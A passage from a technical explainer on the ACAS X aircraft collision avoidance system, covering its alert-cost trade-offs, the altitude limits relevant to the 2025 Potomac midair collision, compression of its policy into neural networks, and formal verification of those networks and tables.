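| Change in strengthenings | not given | +6% |

The risk ratio for TCAS differs by a factor of about 2.5 between the two papers, so it depends heavily on the simulation setup. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons between the two. The 2013 paper is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary gives the reductions in the table, but its main text reports reductions of 50% in all alerts and 68% in reversals.

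ACAS X reduced both risk and alerts because TCAS was not on the best available trade-off curve between them. When two level aircraft approach head-on, TCAS starts to alert about 26 seconds before they pass if they are within about 600 ft vertically. ACAS X does not alert when they are 500 ft apart vertically. Alerts at that separation added many alerts to TCAS's total but prevented few NMACs, so the optimisation could drop them and alert where it would prevent more.

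The same costs cause the increase in strengthenings. ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory it predicts will work and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the simulations, TCAS changed such an advisory to "level off" more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 for ACAS X.

Changing the alert cost would not have solved every problem. In the 2012 results, ACAS X gave 38% more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways. The transition model did not represent such approaches, so it allowed for either aircraft turning at any moment, even when both were flying side by side towards their runways. Raising the alert cost enough to prevent these alerts would also have prevented useful ones elsewhere. The team instead computed a separate table for parallel approaches, which became ACAS Xo.

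The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) cites more recent figures for ACAS Xa from FAA studies, which found a 20% improvement in safety over TCAS and 65% fewer alerts. The safety gain is much smaller than the 2013 figure of 59%, though the studies may have used different encounters as well as a later version of the table. All of these figures come from simulation. ACAS Xa has flown in trials, but no airline was using it when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026.

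### No advisories near the ground

TCAS stops giving advisories below about 900 ft above the ground when the aircraft is descending and about 1,100 ft when climbing. In terms of the rule above, its designers made the alert cost infinite below those heights, so the pilot gets no advisory however much it would reduce the risk of an NMAC.

The altitude limits below which TCAS inhibits alerts were set for two reasons. The first was that early TCAS equipment could not tell whether another aircraft was in the air, so aircraft waiting to take off set off advisories in those coming in to land. Modern transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but according to the NTSB, nobody adjusted the limits afterwards. The second reason, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision inquiry seeks lower altitude threshold for inhibiting alerts*, is that evasive manoeuvres close to the ground are themselves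 dangerous. That reason still applies, although it is a stronger argument against orders to descend than against orders to climb.

TCAS's altitude limits mattered in the January 2025 collision over the Potomac, which killed all 67 people on the jet and the helicopter. The jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. About 20 seconds before impact, its TCAS announced "Traffic, traffic", which warns the crew to look for another aircraft but gives no instruction for avoiding it. The crew had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone, and they were busy with the approach. TCAS issued no instruction because the jet was below 900 ft. The NTSB concluded that the alerting criteria and altitude limits had made TCAS ineffective, and that the crew would probably have obeyed an instruction.

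The current ACAS Xa would not have given an advisory either, since it has the same limits. In the NTSB's simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic warning about eight seconds earlier. When the investigators modified it to give advisories down to 300 ft, the risk of an NMAC fell by more than 90%. Equipping the helicopter with ACAS Xr, with no change to the jet's limits, cut the risk by more than half.

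These simulations are strong evidence that the present limits have a serious drawback, but they measure only the benefit of lowering them. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aeroplanes and helicopters near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 ft vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Only some of those encounters would produce an advisory under a lower limit, but any that did could make a crew abandon a landing unnecessarily. Choosing a new limit requires counting these advisories first. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate whether lower limits in ACAS Xa are feasible, and to require them only if the evaluation finds them safe.

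The FAA must answer such recommendations but need not adopt them. Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* reported in September 2026 that the NTSB had found a third of the answers unacceptable. The NTSB's public criticism focused on a separate proposal for cockpit displays that show the positions other aircraft broadcast. The trade publication The Air Current reported that the FAA said it would update its collision avoidance standards and might revise the altitude limits. The FAA did not commit to requiring ACAS X before industry groups had worked through those standards.

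The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* describes a bill that would set up a committee to consider requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The bill would also have the FAA evaluate lower limits, but the NTSB objected that the bill as introduced did not fully carry out the recommendations on them. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reported that in July 2026 the NTSB was still pressing for legislation that would fully carry them out.

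### Whether one weight is enough, and who chooses it

There is a good argument for using a single rate to trade alerts against NMACs in every kind of encounter. Suppose that 1,000 alerts prevent ten NMACs in one kind of encounter and only one NMAC in another. A system that alerts in the second kind but not the first could move those alerts to the first and prevent nine more NMACs with the same number of alerts. Using one rate everywhere leaves no such improvement to be made, at least within the model. The thresholds in TCAS also trade alerts against risk, but they do so separately in many different rules, and nobody has to state the rate.

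Some alerts are more harmful than others, so the ACAS X team used several different penalties. Loss of trust is harder to model, because it builds up over months of flying and the MDP covers less than a minute. In the model, a pilot's first nuisance alert carries the same penalty as the twentieth, and neither changes how the pilot responds to the next one.

Suppose that policy A would prevent 95% of NMACs if pilots always complied, and that policy B, which alerts less often, would prevent 90%. If pilots ignore one alert in five from A but only one in twenty from B, A prevents 76% of NMACs and B prevents about 86%. A risk ratio calculated with fully compliant pilots would still make A look safer. The alert cost stands in for this lost safety, and designers have to choose it by judgement because the model cannot calculate it.

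The tuning team also changed the costs until the simulated results were acceptable, so the important value judgements were about which results to accept, and the final costs don't show how bad people think a near miss is. Taken literally, the 2013 prototype's rate of 400 alerts to one NMAC would make a collision as bad as more than 4,000 alerts, since fewer than one NMAC in ten is a collision. Holland and colleagues gave priority to safety and required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, though it did not strictly meet this standard because strengthenings increased. The balance between risk and alerts in TCAS, which served as the minimum, came from hand-written rules.

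Another approach is to ask the people affected. Katz and colleagues describe preference elicitation, which infers the balance people want without making them name a number. Typically, each person chooses between pairs of outcomes. For example, someone might prefer a system with 12 NMACs and 15,000 alerts to one with 10 NMACs and 20,000 alerts. That person would accept two more NMACs to avoid 5,000 alerts, and so values preventing one NMAC at less than 2,500 alerts. Further choices narrow the range of possible values.

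How designers weigh alerts against near misses depends on whom they ask. Katz and colleagues list the FAA, the European air traffic research programme, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations. The committees that approve the standards also include airlines and air traffic controllers' unions. Their interests differ by region as well as by occupation. The 500 ft encounters that cause half of American alerts are rare elsewhere, so European members have less to gain from suppressing those alerts and more to gain from reducing alerts when aircraft level off. Neither list includes passengers, who rely on the regulators to represent them.

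## Storing the policy in a neural network and bounding what it can advise

The VerticalCAS table holds a value for each of nine advisories in each of 36.4 million states. These values, about 328 million in all, take up 1.22 GB, which is a lot for the limited memory of a certified aircraft computer. Julian and Kochenderfer replaced the table with nine small neural networks that take up 103 KB.

### Copying the table

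Each of these networks takes three numbers as input (the intruder's relative altitude, the ownship's vertical rate and τ) and passes them through five layers of 25 neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant. It outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This function is called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), written relu(x) = max(0, x). A final layer without the ReLU outputs nine scores, one for each advisory. There is a separate network for each previous advisory because a small network runs faster than a large one that covers every case. The nine networks together contain about 26,000 weights and constants.

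The network has to output a score for each advisory because ACAS X uses the scores to choose an advisory when there are several intruders, to average over uncertain positions and to add penalties computed during flight. The best advisory alone would be enough for a single intruder in a known position.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's scores are from the table's. The loss is usually the squared error, which treats errors in both directions alike, so two networks with equal errors can give different advice. Suppose the table scores a climb at −0.30 and silence at −0.31. These are rewards, so the highest score wins. A network that outputs −0.28 and −0.33 is wrong by 0.02 on each and still advises a climb. Another that outputs −0.32 and −0.29 is wrong by the same amounts but stays silent.

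Julian and Kochenderfer therefore use an asymmetric loss, which heavily penalises errors that could change the chosen advisory. Here e is the network's score minus the table's, N is the number of advisories, and c is a constant they set to 40.

| Advisory | Network's score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the table | too high | e² |
| Best in the table | too low | c × (N − 1) × (e² + abs(e)) |
| Any other | too low | e² |
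| Any other | too high | c × (e² + abs(e)) |

For VerticalCAS, an error of 0.02 in a harmless direction adds 0.0004 to the loss. Overrating a wrong advisory by 0.02 adds 0.8, and underrating the best one by 0.02 adds 6.5. The factor N − 1 compensates for having only one best advisory and eight others. The term abs(e) matters for small errors because the slope of e² approaches zero as e does, yet a small error can swap the ranking of two nearly tied advisories.

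This loss barely penalizes exaggerating the gap between the best advisory and the second-best, so the scores may overstate that gap. This is harmless when the system simply takes the highest score, but it could matter when an online cost should make the system choose a different advisory.

| System | Table | Networks | Number of networks | Same advisory as the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerticalCAS | 1.22 GB | 103 KB | 9 | 94.9% |
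| HorizontalCAS | 40.6 MB | 442 KB | 40 | 97.9% |

Neither row is an exact comparison. The VerticalCAS networks leave out the intruder's vertical rate because the safety proof considered only intruders in level flight. They therefore replace only the level-flight part of the table, which is about 32 MB, and the 94.9% presumably applies to that part alone. The networks are still about 300 times smaller than that part, and adding the missing input would hardly enlarge them. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) uses networks that include this input and have the same hidden layers. HorizontalCAS has one network for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ, and the system rounds τ down to the nearest of the eight. The 40.6 MB appears to cover only those eight values, since a table for all 81 would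 be about ten times as large.

### Why a high agreement score is not enough

The VerticalCAS networks give a different advisory from the table in about one state in twenty. Many of these differences are probably harmless, because near the boundary between two advisories their scores are almost equal and either is acceptable. The percentage does not distinguish such a state from one where the table advises a climb and the network gives no advisory.

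It also leaves out the states between the grid points, where the network still produces scores. A network with one input x and two neurons is enough to show what can happen there. Let the neurons be a = relu(x) and b = relu(x − 1), and let m be the score for alerting minus the score for silence:

m = a − 2b − 0.5

The system alerts when m is positive. At x = 0 and x = 2, m is −0.5, so a check of those two points finds no alerts. But at x = 1, m is +0.5, and the network alerts. Testing more points shrinks the untested gaps between them but cannot eliminate them.

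Julian and colleagues found cases of bad advice in their earlier VerticalCAS networks, although plots of the networks' advisories looked like smoothed copies of the table's. They searched for states in which the network gave an advisory that no later strengthening or reversal was guaranteed to make safe, even though a better advisory was available. They divided the regions where this could happen into 42,032 slices and ran a verifier on each. It found at least one such state in 3,957 slices (9.4%). The share of bad states may be much smaller, because one bad state is enough for a slice to count. Most of the cases were "clear of conflict" advisories, and they were most common about seven seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Some may come from the table, which allows some risk.

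### Bounding a network over a cell

A verifier calculates limits on the scores that hold at every point in a cell, or small box of states, so it also covers the states between test points.

Take the same two neurons, reverse the signs of their weights in the output, and consider the cell from x = 0 to x = 2:

m = 2b − a − 0.5

This network never alerts in the cell. As x increases, m falls from −0.5 to −1.5 at the midpoint, then rises back to −0.5. The verifier has to prove the absence of alerts without trying every x.

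The simplest method, interval bounds, computes a minimum and a maximum for each neuron from those of its inputs. In this network, a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1. The largest m, 1.5, would come from a = 0 and b = 1, so the method cannot rule out an alert. The bound is valid but too loose, because a is 0 only at x = 0 and b is 1 only at x = 2. The earlier network, which does alert, has the same interval bounds.

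Symbolic bounds are tighter because they keep track of how each neuron depends on x. Throughout the cell, a is simply x. The neuron b is harder, since it is off below x = 1 and on above it. However, b never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends of the cell, so b is at most x/2. Substituting this gives

m ≤ 2 × (x/2) − x − 0.5 = −0.5

The two terms in x cancel, which proves that the network never alerts in this cell.

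When symbolic bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the cell. If it splits this one at x = 1, b is off throughout the left half, where m = −x − 0.5, and on throughout the right half, where m = x − 2.5. In both halves, m is at most −0.5. Interval bounds would still fail on the right half because they allow m to reach 0.5. ReluVal, the verifier Julian and Kochenderfer used for their safety proofs, combines symbolic bounds with splitting.

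Exact solvers instead split the problem into cases according to whether each undecided neuron is on or off. In each case the network is a linear formula, so linear programming can find its largest value in the cell. The example has one undecided neuron, which gives two cases. A network with 300 undecided neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many for any computer to check one by one. Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and splits on a neuron only when it has to. If its search ends without finding an input that breaks the property, no such input exists.

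A verifier is sound if its bounds always contain the network's true outputs, and complete if it always reaches a yes or no given enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called PyRAT, whose developers claim it is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. A safety proof needs a sound verifier. If that verifier is incomplete, it may leave a question open, but it does not give a false assurance.

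### Finding the possible advisories in every cell

For each cell, the verifier takes each advisory in turn and tries to prove that it never has the best score there. The advisories it cannot rule out form the cell's set of possible advisories. This set includes every advisory the network gives in that cell and may include some it never gives. In the two-neuron examples, the set for the network that never alerts contains only silence, and the set for the other network contains both silence and an alert.

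Julian and Kochenderfer divided the VerticalCAS states into 653,600 cells, with smaller cells where the aircraft are close in altitude. Running 52.5 million ReluVal queries on these cells took 5.54 hours of processor time, or about 0.4 milliseconds per query. HorizontalCAS required 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours. Each query is quick because the cells are small enough that most neurons are either on or off throughout a cell. When Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged the HorizontalCAS cells to allow for position errors of up to 5% of the range, ReluVal took about a hundred times as long.

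A cell with two possible advisories makes any later proof less precise, because the proof has to assume that either advisory could be issued anywhere in the cell. Smaller cells reduce this imprecision, but only cells on a boundary between advisories need to be small. Katz and colleagues (2021) therefore use an algorithm to choose the cell sizes. It starts with one cell that covers every state. If the verifier finds more than one possible advisory in a cell, the algorithm splits the cell and checks each piece. It stops splitting a piece when only one advisory is possible there or the piece reaches a minimum size.

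The plain version cuts a cell in half along every dimension, so with four inputs, one cell becomes sixteen. The "informed" version first runs the network at the corners of the cell. If the network gives different advisories at different corners, the algorithm splits the cell without calling the verifier, and only along the dimensions in which the advisory differs between neighbouring corners. If the advisory is the same at every corner, the algorithm still has to call the verifier, because the advisory may change between the corners, as it does in the first two-neuron network.

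| Method | Time, intruder's vertical rate fixed | Time, all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform small cells | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimate) |
| Split along every dimension | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Informed splitting | 5.5 s | 656 s |

With all four inputs, informed splitting is about 24 times as fast as uniform cells. It works well because a collision-avoidance policy gives the same advisory over large regions. In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as does the number of corners. The method therefore suits networks that take a few physical quantities and would not work for one that takes camera images.

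### The ACAS Xu benchmark

A long-standing benchmark for comparing verifiers uses the early ACAS Xu prototypes. It has 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 neurons in six layers, and five output scores. The lowest score determines the turn advisory. The benchmark also has ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards the ownship. Verifiers check four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

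When researchers first checked these properties with Reluplex, instances took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). In the 2026 competition, each tool had 116 seconds per instance, and three of the 13 tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) solved all 186 instances. PyRAT took less than three seconds on most of them and more than ten on only a few.

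Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since all three ran on machines with graphics processors. But nnenum also completed every proof in time without one, so better methods probably explain much of the rest. Splitting is still essential. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates linear bounds without splitting, completed only 54 of the 139 proofs. Verifiers have also become easier to build. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made Vibecheck, which came second overall, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent.

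The other 47 instances are violations, so the networks do not satisfy all ten properties. Judging by the order of the instances, 39 of the violations concern a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. The number of violations is a poor measure of danger, because breaking this rule causes needless alerts but does not in itself put the aircraft on a collision course.

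### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The rounding depends on details such as the order of additions, so two programs can calculate slightly different scores from the same network and input. When two advisories have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one the program selects. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that runs on the aircraft.

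The competition's organisers met this problem when they checked counterexamples, the inputs that tools submit to show that a network violates a property. In earlier years they relaxed the constraints slightly to allow for rounding, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they ran every submitted input through one fixed version of a standard program and required it to meet the input constraints exactly. If the output fell short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard program also rounds, so the borderline cases remain partly arbitrary.

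One way to guard against rounding error is to prove that a forbidden advisory loses by more than any possible rounding error. In the two-neuron network that never alerts, the no-alert option beats every other advisory by at least 0.5, so rounding could not change the result. Another way is to include rounding error in the bounds themselves. PyRAT does this when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

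Verifiers can also have bugs. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer. A failed counterexample is less serious than a false proof because it raises a false alarm rather than hiding a fault.

A tool can also give the correct answer without proving it. SobolBox, which searches for violations by testing selected points, correctly reported that 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties hold. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Anyone relying on a verifier therefore needs to know how it reached its answer. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that others can check.

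### Safe advisories and safe encounters

Proving all ten properties would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because each is an open-loop property, meaning that it describes the network's output at a single moment. For example, one property rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. A network could satisfy it by alternating between strong left and strong right turns every second, and the ownship would weave slightly while still flying towards the intruder.

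The properties also leave many states unchecked, and aircraft that follow the ACAS Xu networks collide in some simulated encounters. Adding more properties of the same kind would not solve the problem, because an advisory's safety depends on later advisories and on how both aircraft respond. A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to combine the possible advisories in each cell with the aircraft's motion, second by second.

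## Proving that no near miss can be reached

Julian and Kochenderfer combine the advisories with the motion by following every possible encounter at once. A simulation tracks one pair of aircraft. Their program instead keeps a list of all the cells an encounter could be in at a given moment, and uses it to work out the list for the next second. This is forward reachability analysis, and it runs as follows:

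1. List every cell in which an encounter can begin.
2. For each cell on the list, look up the advisories that the verifier could not rule out there.
3. For each of those advisories, calculate bounds on where the aircraft can be one second later, given the assumed limits on their motion.
4. Start a new list with every cell that overlaps those bounds, and add the cells at the edge of sensor range, where an intruder may appear late.
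5. If the new list contains an NMAC cell, stop, because the proof has failed. If it is identical to the previous list, stop, because the proof has succeeded. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the new list.

For VerticalCAS, the first list holds every cell with τ = 40 seconds. The calculation also has to track the previous advisory, because it determines which of the nine networks gives the next advisory.

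### The toy example under every possible drift

In the toy example each cell is a single level, so the lists are exact and short enough to write out. With two seconds left and the intruder one level above the ownship, the policy with an alert cost of 0.05 alerts. This widens the gap to two levels, and the intruder's drift then makes it 1, 2 or 3. With one second left, the policy alerts again at level 1 and stays silent at levels 2 and 3. The gap can therefore end at 1, 2, 3 or 4 but not at 0, so an NMAC is impossible.

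The table gives the lists for both alert costs, assuming that an alert at h = 0 orders a descent. Negative values of h give mirror images.

| Alert cost | Starting h | Levels after one second | Levels when time runs out | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 | fails |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | succeeds |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 | succeeds |
| 0.30 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | fails |
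| 0.30 | 1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 | fails |
| 0.30 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 4 | fails |

With the lower alert cost, the policy is safe from every start except h = 0. With the higher cost, the proof also fails from one and two levels away. It fails from h = 2 just as it does from h = 0, although an NMAC is only one-sixth as likely from h = 2.

The toy example stops when time runs out, but a real encounter may continue. An intruder flying in the same direction as the ownship at the same speed never passes it, so the two must stay vertically separated indefinitely. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore hold τ at zero and keep calculating. Suppose the toy system likewise kept applying the policy it uses in the last second, with an alert cost of 0.05. From any level above zero, that policy leads only to levels above zero, so a list of all those levels would stay the same every second and no NMAC could ever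 occur.

The same argument works for the real systems. Each list depends only on the one before it, so once two successive lists are identical, all later ones are too. The lists could also settle into a repeating cycle, and then it is enough to check every list in the cycle. Because the number of cells is finite, one of these must eventually happen, though it could take impractically long. In Julian and Kochenderfer's experiments, the lists always settled.

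### One VerticalCAS cell

Consider a cell in which a level intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft/s. The only possible advisory is DES1500, and the pilot accelerates downward at exactly 12.2 ft/s². Over one second this acceleration lowers the ownship by 6.1 ft, compared with keeping its original rate. The bounds one second later are

lowest h = 200 − 2 + 6.1 = 204.1 ft

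highest h = 210 − 0 + 6.1 = 216.1 ft

and the ownship's vertical rate is now between −12.2 and −10.2 ft/s.

These ranges form a box that includes some impossible states, such as a gap of 204.1 ft with the ownship descending at 12.2 ft/s. To reach that gap, the ownship must have begun by climbing at 2 ft/s, and it would now be descending at 10.2 ft/s. Julian and Kochenderfer exclude such states with one more bound. Whatever the ownship's acceleration, twice the new gap plus the new vertical rate equals twice the old gap minus the old rate. For this cell, the result must lie between 398 and 420. The impossible state gives 396, so the program discards it.

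The next list can hold only whole grid cells, so every cell that the remaining region touches goes on it. If every cell is 10 ft high and 2 ft/s wide, the region touches four, which cover gaps from 200 to 220 ft and rates from −14 to −10 ft/s. (The real cells average about 16 ft by 2 ft/s and are smaller where the aircraft are close in altitude.) The four cells cover four times the area that aircraft from the original cell can reach. One of the extra states has a gap of only 200 ft, and the next step has to treat it as reachable.

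This rounding up makes safety harder to prove, but it cannot produce a false proof of safety. The first list contains every state in which an encounter can begin. If one list contains every state the aircraft could be in, so does the next, because the program allows for every advisory the network might give and every motion within the limits, and keeps every cell that the resulting states touch. If no list contains an NMAC cell, no encounter within the limits includes an NMAC. But an NMAC cell may be on a list only because of states that no aircraft can reach, so a failed proof does not show that an NMAC is possible.

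### The baseline results

Julian and Kochenderfer began with the tightest limits on motion, labeled δ = 0, and later widened them to see when the proof would fail. At δ = 0, a VerticalCAS pilot who receives an advisory accelerates at exactly the average rate in the MDP. The one exception is "clear of conflict", which allows accelerations of up to 3 ft/s² in either direction. The intruder stays level. In HorizontalCAS, the intruder does not turn, and the ownship turns only when advised, at exactly 1.5°/s for a weak turn or 3.5°/s for a strong one. The average strong turn in the MDP is 3°/s, so the proof assumes a slightly sharper turn than the MDP does.

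| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Smallest separation | 390 ft vertically at τ = 0 | 1,046 ft horizontally |
| Lists stop changing | 29 s after τ = 0 | 115 s after τ = 0 |

Both systems are safe within these limits, with separations well above the NMAC thresholds of 100 ft and 500 ft. The smallest VerticalCAS gap grows to 530 ft by the time the lists stop changing.

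HorizontalCAS needs so many more cells partly because each cell covers just one degree of relative heading. Horizontal motion is also harder to bound because the new position depends on sines and cosines of uncertain angles. Bounds on range and bearing turned out very loose, so Julian and Kochenderfer trained networks that take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side. They bound each term in the equations of motion separately and add the results. The resulting bounds are valid but still somewhat loose, because the terms may not all reach their extremes together.

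They also used HorizontalCAS to examine how close an intruder can be before the ownship has to start avoiding it, which matters when the ownship is busy avoiding another aircraft. The proof succeeded for intruders that start outside a circle reaching 11,600 ft ahead of the ownship and 2,000 ft behind it, but failed for a smaller circle reaching 10,000 ft ahead. The proof therefore doesn't depend on advisories given outside the larger circle, so a verifier could use coarser cells there.

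### What happens between the seconds

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) argues that Julian and Kochenderfer's method is not fully sound because it checks the aircraft's positions only once a second. An NMAC could begin and end between two checks.

The objection that a near miss could occur between checks is correct in general, but the baseline margins are wide enough to rule one out here. The HorizontalCAS aircraft close at no more than 385 ft/s, and no moment is more than half a second from a check. The separation between checks can therefore be at most 193 ft less than at the nearest check, which still leaves over 850 ft. In VerticalCAS, the vertical gap changes by only about 21 ft in half a second. A proof with a thinner margin or faster aircraft would need a closer analysis of the time between checks.

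Clavière and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu prototype networks with faster aircraft, an ownship flying at 700 ft/s and an intruder at 600 ft/s. Flying head-on, these aircraft could cross the 1,000-ft width of the NMAC zone in about 0.8 seconds. They therefore calculated bounds that hold throughout each second, in ten short steps, and used ReluVal to find the possible advisories.

The encounters they analyzed begin when an intruder at the same altitude comes within 8,000 ft. They divided these starting states into 198,764 boxes and split any box for which the proof failed, up to twice. After about 12 days on a 24-core machine, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting states. The figure was about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right, and 85% to 100% for those from other directions.

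The 90.3% figure weights every starting box equally, however often real aircraft meet that way, so it is not a probability of safety. The remaining 9.7% were not proved safe, which does not mean they are unsafe. The result also assumes motion as restricted as at δ = 0, with the intruder flying straight and the ownship turning at exactly the advised rate.

In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues checked a much smaller set of encounters with the same networks. The ten encounters included a head-on approach, an overtaking intruder, and intruders closing from either side. Using two tools, NNV and nnenum, they verified that all ten were safe. In most cases NNV allowed the ownship's starting position to vary by 100 ft in each direction. When the intruder was chasing the ownship, NNV ran out of memory unless the position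 varied along only one axis. With nnenum, the position could vary by 5,000 ft along one axis and 200 ft along the other.

The nnenum tool can handle larger regions because it splits a set of states whenever more than one advisory is possible. Each piece then has a single advisory and is small enough that linear equations approximate its motion well. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues support this approximation by noting that the results resemble simulations. That is good evidence, but a strict proof would also need a bound on the error. Their system updates its advisory every two seconds rather than every second, and the results cover only the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude.

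Ten encounters are a small sample of the possible ones, though each result covers a region of starting positions, where a simulation would cover only one. Other verification methods have similar limits. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and able to handle large problems. According to *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), exact checks of a network together with the motion it controls are possible in principle, but they take so much computation that many researchers use sound but incomplete tools instead. That paper tries to make verification easier by searching for a controller with a provable safety property, instead of training one and then checking it.

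### Proofs about the real ACAS X tables

Another approach uses algebra instead of following encounters step by step. It works out where an advisory is safe, then checks whether the system gives the advisory only there. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues did this for ACAS Xa as part of its development in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

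The safe region of an advisory is the set of intruder positions from which no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur if the pilot obeys. If the ownship is level and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, a pilot who responds at once with the least acceleration allowed, a quarter of g, reaches the ordered rate in 3.1 seconds and is 211 ft higher after ten seconds. A pilot who responds more strongly will be higher still. Therefore, if the aircraft lose horizontal separation after ten seconds, any level intruder less than 111 ft above the ownship's original altitude is safe.

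A slow response changes this greatly, because the pilot in the model can do the opposite of the advisory during the delay. If the delay lasts three seconds and the pilot accelerates downward at a third of g, the ownship is still 76 ft below its original altitude after ten seconds. An intruder would then have to be at least 177 ft below that original altitude to guarantee safety.

Jeannin and colleagues derived general formulas for these regions and proved them correct in KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers every instant, not just whole seconds, and has no time limit. The formulas use symbols for the delay and the accelerations, so they still apply when those values change. However, the proof assumes a simple model of flight in which both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, the intruder's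 vertical rate never changes, and the ownship knows exactly where the intruder is.

Checking the ACAS X table then requires only arithmetic. At each grid point, a program tests whether the intruder is in the safe region for the table's advisory. In a first check of a 2014 version, Jeannin and colleagues examined about 4.5 million head-on states. In 32,782 of them (0.7%), the table's advisory was not safe, although another advisory would have been. In a further 11,524, no advisory was safe.

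In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) then checked nearly all of the next version's grid, about 649 billion points. With a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion conflicts (2.3%) in which a better advisory was available, and with no delay, 15.6 billion (2.4%). The other 97.7% or so include the points at which no advisory could help, so they are not all safe.

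In one conflict, the ownship was climbing at 3,000 ft/min and an intruder 1,200 ft above it was descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the aircraft would have passed through each other's altitude early and been about 1,000 ft apart vertically when they met. The table advised "do not climb". An ownship that levelled off would have been 67 ft from the intruder vertically about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the development team began improving that part of the system.

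Such conflicts are good places to look for faults, but many may be harmless. The comparison leaves out the online costs and assumes that the pilot follows one advisory for the rest of the encounter, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. Even finding no conflicts at any grid point would not have proved the table safe, because ACAS X interpolates the scores between grid points, and the highest interpolated score can belong to an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points.

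### Advisories that can still be put right

The system chooses an advisory every second, so it is too strict to reject every advisory that would be unsafe to follow indefinitely. Jeannin and colleagues therefore later introduced "safeable" regions. An advisory is safeable if the system can still prevent an NMAC after the pilot has followed it for one second. For example, a climb toward an intruder above the ownship may be unsafe if it continues, but it is safeable if a strong descent one second later would still prevent an NMAC.

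To find the safeable region, Julian and colleagues take the two most extreme paths that the ownship could follow during that second and test whether the strongest available reversal or strengthening would keep the aircraft apart. If the policy gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in the safeable region can always still be made safe, so an NMAC never occurs. A verifier such as Reluplex can therefore check a claim about the whole encounter by checking individual outputs of the network, without tracking the aircraft's motion.

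VerticalCAS receives τ but not the closing speed, so its inputs don't determine how long the aircraft will stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally. Julian and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the aircraft stay that close indefinitely. Because Reluplex handles only linear constraints, they also replace the curved edges of the regions with straight lines, placed so that the area to check can only grow. The check found bad advisories in the earlier VerticalCAS networks, so it did not prove those networks safe.

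### An intruder that manoeuvres

All of these safe regions assume that the intruder holds its course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) drops that assumption and treats the encounter as a two-player game. The ownship's pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder may then change its own acceleration, within a fixed limit, any number of times. The ownship wins if no NMAC ever occurs.

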